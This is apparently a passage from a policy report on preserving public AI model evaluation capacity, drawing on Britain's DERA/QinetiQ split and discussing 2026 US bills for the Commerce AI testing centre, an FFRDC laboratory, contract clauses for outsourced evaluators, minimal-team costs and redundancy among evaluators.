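Selling all of DERA would have transferred its joint projects with the United States and other countries to a private company, and those countries objected, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. Ministers then proposed to sell up to three-quarters of the agency. The House of Commons Defence Committee still thought the risks far outweighed the benefits, and said the plan relied on a "wing and a prayer" (Public Finance's *MPs slam revised plans for defence research sell-off* (2000)).

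The government went ahead in July 2001, turning about three-quarters of DERA into a company called QinetiQ and keeping the rest in the ministry as the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). A minister told Parliament that the ministry had kept the work that "could not easily be transferred to the private sector" (Hansard (2002)). Under the plan in Hansard (2000), just under 3,000 people would stay to oversee defence science, give impartial advice, manage research with allies and run sensitive programmes, including chemical and biological work.

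In late 2000, officials and DERA's own experts went through the agency's divisions, teams and individual staff to give each of its two successor organisations a workable mix of skills. The two then operated separately for about six months before the legal split, according to Hansard (2002). A trial period like this can reveal a missing skill while managers can still move people back.

The private equity firm Carlyle bought a stake in QinetiQ in 2003, and the company joined the stock market in 2006. By 2007 the government had received £576 million after costs and still held shares worth more than £200 million, according to the National Audit Office's *The Privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007). The auditors estimated that the Carlyle sale raised £90 million less than it should have, because the Ministry of Defence had picked a preferred bidder before settling questions that affected the price. The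 ministry disagreed. The business did well and expanded into the United States. RUSI's *The Privatization of Qinetiq* quotes the auditors' overall verdict on value for money as "mixed".

These findings mostly concern the sale price and QinetiQ's prospects, so they are weak evidence on whether Dstl kept enough expertise. The ministry's later plans are slightly better evidence. In 2002–03, Dstl and QinetiQ did about 90 percent of the ministry's applied and corporate research, and the ministry expected to open 60 percent of the programme to competition by 2009–10 (Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Minutes of Evidence*). Without its own scientists, the ministry would have struggled to judge the bids.

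The riskiest part of the split was testing. QinetiQ received a 25-year contract to operate the ranges where the armed forces test equipment. A test range is fairly easy to transfer because its staff and equipment can move together, but it is hard to replace. A government that divides an AI institute should also ask how hard each team would be to get back. Standard tests of general ability could go to private firms. The state should keep the test records and the people who choose what to test, compare models' answers with classified knowledge and work with allied institutes.

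### A legal basis and steady money

No law specifically requires the Commerce Department to maintain its AI testing centre. Three proposals from the first half of 2026, when the centre was still called CAISI, would change that. The AI Security and Innovation Act has advanced furthest. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Four senators from both parties had introduced the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) in February. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a broader draft by Representative Jay Obernolte, who also sponsored the AI Security and Innovation Act, and Representative Lori Trahan. It lost the support of most Democrats because it would override many state AI laws.

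| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Future of AI Innovation Act | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Test American and foreign models for security risks, and track AI progress | Develop voluntary guidelines and test methods | License and oversee private auditors, among other duties |
| Power over developers | None, so tests need their agreement | No new enforcement power | Developers must have a licensed auditor but can ignore its advice |
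| Money authorised | $20 million a year for 2027–2032 | No sum in the section on the centre | $300 million for 2027–2029 |
| End date | Five years after it becomes law | None for the centre, seven years for a related testing programme | Funding authorised for three years |
| Latest recorded step | Committee approval on 25 June | Sent to a Senate committee on 26 February | Discussion draft in June |

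The figures for the Great American AI Act come from Cybersecurity Dive and Transformer. Any of these proposals that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will expire with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Authorising money only permits Congress to spend it, and legislators must then provide it in a separate law, usually every year. Obernolte proposed raising the House bill's figure to $100 million a year but withdrew the amendment. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed in July that the centre could use more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Yet Congress had given it $10 million in each of the previous three years. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still releasing spending bills for the 2027 financial year on 12 November, six weeks after that year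 began. Such delays make it hard for a centre to promise researchers jobs, because it doesn't know its budget.

The House bill's dates also don't match. It authorises money until September 2032, but the law would end five years after it took effect. If Congress passed it in December 2026, the centre would lose its legal basis in December 2031, with nine months of authorised funding left. A fixed end date forces legislators to reconsider whether they need the centre, but a compulsory review after five years would do the same without making closure the default.

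The bill would have done little to prevent the centre's troubles in 2026. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would require the Commerce Secretary to appoint a qualified director within three months, but the director would have no fixed term and could choose whether to publish evaluations. However, the bill would require annual reports to Congress on the centre's budget and any shortage of skilled staff, which would make slow decline easier to notice.

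The Senate bill could accidentally make old records unusable. It allows only the centre and the company concerned to see a company's confidential material. If a later government moved the centre's work elsewhere, the new evaluators might be unable to read the files they had inherited. A sentence extending access to the centre's legal successors would solve this.

NIST, which houses the centre, could also give it more money without a new law. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders can redirect about 70 percent of a $1.1 billion research account. But a later director could move the money away just as easily. IFP also supports a nonprofit NIST Foundation, which could accept money from companies and charities. That might work well for fellowships, but if the foundation paid for evaluations, companies would be helping to fund the people who examine their models.

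A public evaluator can gain influence without a strong law. UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers, but it works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. According to Transformer, it is more influential in government than its American counterpart. This influence depends on personal relationships, so it may not survive a change of government.

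### A national AI laboratory with an outside operator

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department pay for an AI laboratory run as a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). A university or nonprofit would operate it and employ its staff.

This would free the laboratory from civil service pay scales. The Federation says that new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay ceiling for most government employees, and that senior researchers earn at least five times as much. An FFRDC could pay more than that ceiling, but probably still less than the leading companies, and federal rules limit how much of a contractor's salaries the government will cover. The Federation expects some researchers to accept lower pay in return for the freedom to choose important problems and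 publish their results.

The operator must act in the public interest and have no conflicting business interests. Its employees are not civil servants, so the White House could not dismiss the laboratory's director as directly as it dismissed CAISI's. But the department would still approve the work and request the money, and its agreement with the operator could last no more than five years before renewal. The Federation acknowledges that earlier FFRDCs have been micromanaged, have taken on work outside their original purpose and have had their contracts renewed without enough study of the alternatives.

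A state can replace the operator of a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) without breaking up the laboratory, much as Britain did at the National Physical Laboratory. Los Alamos has changed operators twice since 2006 and remained the same institution.

An FFRDC is slow to set up. The Commerce Department's existing one, for cybersecurity, took 17 months from the first public notice to the signed contract, while Britain created its AI taskforce and began testing models in about seven months. So the department would need to start well before it needed the laboratory. The Federation suggests a prototype with dozens of researchers, costing a few tens of millions of dollars a year. It compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

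The laboratory could not simply replace the department's existing AI testing centre. Federal rules require the sponsoring department to have enough expertise to judge an FFRDC's work, and the Federation assigns that job to the centre. Closing the centre to pay for the laboratory would remove the people meant to supervise it.

### Contract terms for an outsourced evaluation programme

A government that hires a private evaluator can still secure the right to continue the work without it. The following clauses are an illustration, not legal drafting:

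1. **Ownership.** The government owns all tests, scoring software and results that the evaluator produces under this contract. The evaluator lists any older tools it uses, and gives the government a permanent licence to run, change and share them for public purposes.
2. **Deposit.** Within 30 days of each evaluation, the evaluator delivers working copies of the tests, settings, logs and full model answers. Once a year, government staff repeat one evaluation using only these copies.
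3. **Reuse.** The evaluator may use tests that are neither secret nor classified for other customers for three years. This licence is not exclusive.
4. **Model access.** Every access agreement with an AI developer also covers the government and any replacement evaluator it appoints, under the same rules on secrecy.
5. **Takeover.** If the evaluator misses two deadlines in a year or stops work for 14 days, the government may run the service or appoint a replacement. The evaluator must help for six months at the contract price and may not stop its staff from joining the new operator.
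6. **Conflicts.** If an AI developer acquires more than 10 percent of the evaluator, the government may end the contract without compensation for lost profit.
7. **Continuity.** A fall in the evaluator's profits, credit rating or market does not release it from these duties.

The deposit clause is needed because a right to data is of little use if somebody else owns the only copy. Later researchers could still get Landsat images from the commercial years because public archives held them. A deposit can also be incomplete without anyone noticing, so the clause requires staff to test it every year by trying to reproduce an old result. If they can't, they can still ask the people who produced it.

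The reuse clause lets the evaluator earn something from its work, which should lower its bid. By contrast, the government took years to recover EOSAT's exclusive rights. Without the model access clause, a government could take over the tests and the staff but have no unreleased models to examine, a problem peculiar to AI evaluation. Developers may resist this clause because they would be agreeing to share a model with evaluators they hadn't yet met. The government could offer them the right to object to a particular replacement on grounds of security or competition.

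Takeover rights have worked on Britain's railways. The government took over East Coast main line services in 2009 and again in 2018, when private operators could no longer meet their commitments, and the trains kept running. The tracks were already public, the trains were leased and most staff moved with the service. An AI evaluator's staff could leave much more easily, so a takeover clause protects tests and records better than a team.

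American bankruptcy law generally prevents a customer from cancelling a contract merely because the supplier has gone bankrupt, so missed work triggers the takeover clause instead. Officials can prove that a supplier has missed work, and suppliers usually do so before they go bankrupt. Officials must also be willing to use the clause, and no agency has been willing to use its march-in rights.

### What a minimal team would cost

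A government that will not pay for a full institute can keep a small one that is able to expand. Suppose it keeps 12 technical staff: four who test hacking ability, three who cover chemistry and biology, two who study how models behave when they act on their own, two software engineers and one person who manages the records. The costs below use IFP's rate of about $350,000 a post, plus 10 percent for overheads. They then add 10 percent of that total for outside contracts and 8 percent of it for computing.

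| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 12 technical posts | $4.2 million |
| Other overheads | $0.42 million |
| Outside contracts | $0.46 million |
| Computing | $0.37 million |
| Higher pay for three senior people | $0.52 million |
| Total | About $6 million |

The last item assumes three people earn roughly $290,000 each, the highest salary the House bill would allow. That bill would let the centre hire up to 15 experts outside the usual pay rules, enough for a team of this size but not for a large institute. At the same rates but without the higher pay, the $10 million Congress gave CAISI for 2026 would cover about 22 technical posts.

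In the earlier example, closing the American centre and rebuilding it over two years would cost $230 million, including the harm from delay. If a team of 12 could halve that cost by training new recruits and keeping companies' cooperation, it would save $115 million when the full centre was needed again. Keeping the team for a year at $6 million would be worthwhile if the chance of needing the full centre that year was above about 5 percent. The 50 percent saving is a guess, and a team with too little access to new models would save much less.

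#### Regular exercises

A small team can lose skills that it rarely uses. At least once a year, it should evaluate a new model against a deadline, covering every step from negotiating access to briefing ministers. A new member should lead part of the work from the written instructions. Wherever that person has to ask a colleague for help, the instructions are missing something the team knows.

Since the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, its weapons laboratories have kept designers in practice with computer simulations, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and annual assessments of existing weapons. But the government stopped producing Fogbank, a material used in some warheads, and later had to relearn how to make it. Exercises therefore preserve only the skills they include. For the same reason, an AI team should rotate through its rarer tests rather than repeat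 the same hacking test every year.

#### Archived results and models

The archive should hold the questions, settings and full answers as well as the scores, so that a later team can check whether an old test was faulty. Some of the models are also worth keeping. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Evaluators can store downloadable models themselves. For closed models, an access agreement could require the developer to keep the tested version for ten years and let a public evaluator return to it. Leaving that copy with the developer avoids creating another target for thieves.

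#### Sharing among allies

Allied institutes can divide the rarer specialisms among themselves. Small countries would gain most, since they may be unable to support a full range of specialists. Five countries that each kept 12 testers would have 60 in total, and at American prices each country would pay about $6 million a year. The House bill would let the American centre share information and exchange staff with similar institutes, except those in countries the law treats as foreign adversaries.

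Countries that cooperate will still hold back some classified knowledge from each other, and a developer that trusts one government with an unreleased model may not want to give it to five. A partner's institute may also be closed or under new instructions when a country needs its help. Each country should therefore keep its own copy of shared tests and at least one person who can run them. Allies may also stop cooperating if a public institute becomes a private company, as their objections to the sale of DERA suggest.

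### Whether public ownership offers enough protection

America's AI testing centre has always been public, and its troubles came from the government that owns it. An opponent of public evaluation could fairly argue that an independent nonprofit with several sources of income would have been freer to publish. A law, a larger budget or a special pay scale would not remove this problem, because the same government would still choose the director and could still ask Congress to cut the centre's funding.

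Some political control is proper. Voters elect governments partly to set priorities, and a laboratory that nobody could redirect might spend years on questions that no longer mattered. The greater danger is that a single office could stop the tests, hide the results and disperse the staff. Spreading the capacity across several bodies reduces that danger, but only if they don't all depend on the same office.

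Suppose there is a chance c that one event, such as a president's decision, disables every evaluator in a given decade. Otherwise, each evaluator separately has a chance q of failing. With n evaluators, the chance of losing them all is

c + (1 − c)qⁿ

In an invented example where c is 10 percent and q is 20 percent, a single evaluator has a 28 percent chance of being lost. The chance of losing every evaluator is about 14 percent with two and about 11 percent with three, and it can never fall below 10 percent because adding evaluators doesn't remove the shared danger. If the second evaluator answered to somebody else and this reduced c to 2 percent, the chance of losing both would be about 6 percent. A second evaluator under different control can therefore be worth more than a third or fourth under the same control.

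In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The programme would draw on the department's knowledge of nuclear weapons and give the government a second evaluator alongside the Commerce Department, but the president would control both. The Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress and already has a staff that assesses technology, could hold copies of the Commerce Department's test records and repeat a few tests each year. Universities and allied institutes would add more independence but have less access to classified information.

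Spreading capacity across several bodies also has drawbacks. Each new body needs its own managers, secure computers and agreements with developers, and each extra copy of a secret test makes the questions more likely to leak. If a country has only four people who can test models for nuclear risks, splitting them into two groups would weaken the work. General testing and records are therefore best to duplicate, while rare specialists may do better in one place with good pay and several customers.

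States can also spread the work among private evaluators while a public body decides who does it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors and assign them to developers. Participating developers would pay fees to fund the system. The proposal is based on the same worry about political control. It predicts that recent Supreme Court decisions will make federal agencies less independent, and concludes that much of the technical work should take place outside them, under government oversight.

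The clearinghouse would fix one weakness of private evaluation by preventing developers from choosing auditors they expect to be lenient. Fees would also make the auditors less dependent on annual budgets. But joining would be voluntary, and the developers with the most to hide would have the strongest reason not to join. The Great American AI Act would go further by requiring developers to have a licensed auditor, though they could still ignore the auditor's advice.

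As a federal body, the clearinghouse would be open to political pressure. A government could accredit friendly auditors or assign difficult ones to unimportant models. The testers' expertise would be harder to remove, and a later government could hire them or give them better assignments. That advantage depends on having enough auditors. If only one or two firms survived, the clearinghouse might hesitate to punish them, as England's forensic regulator may hesitate to punish its main supplier.
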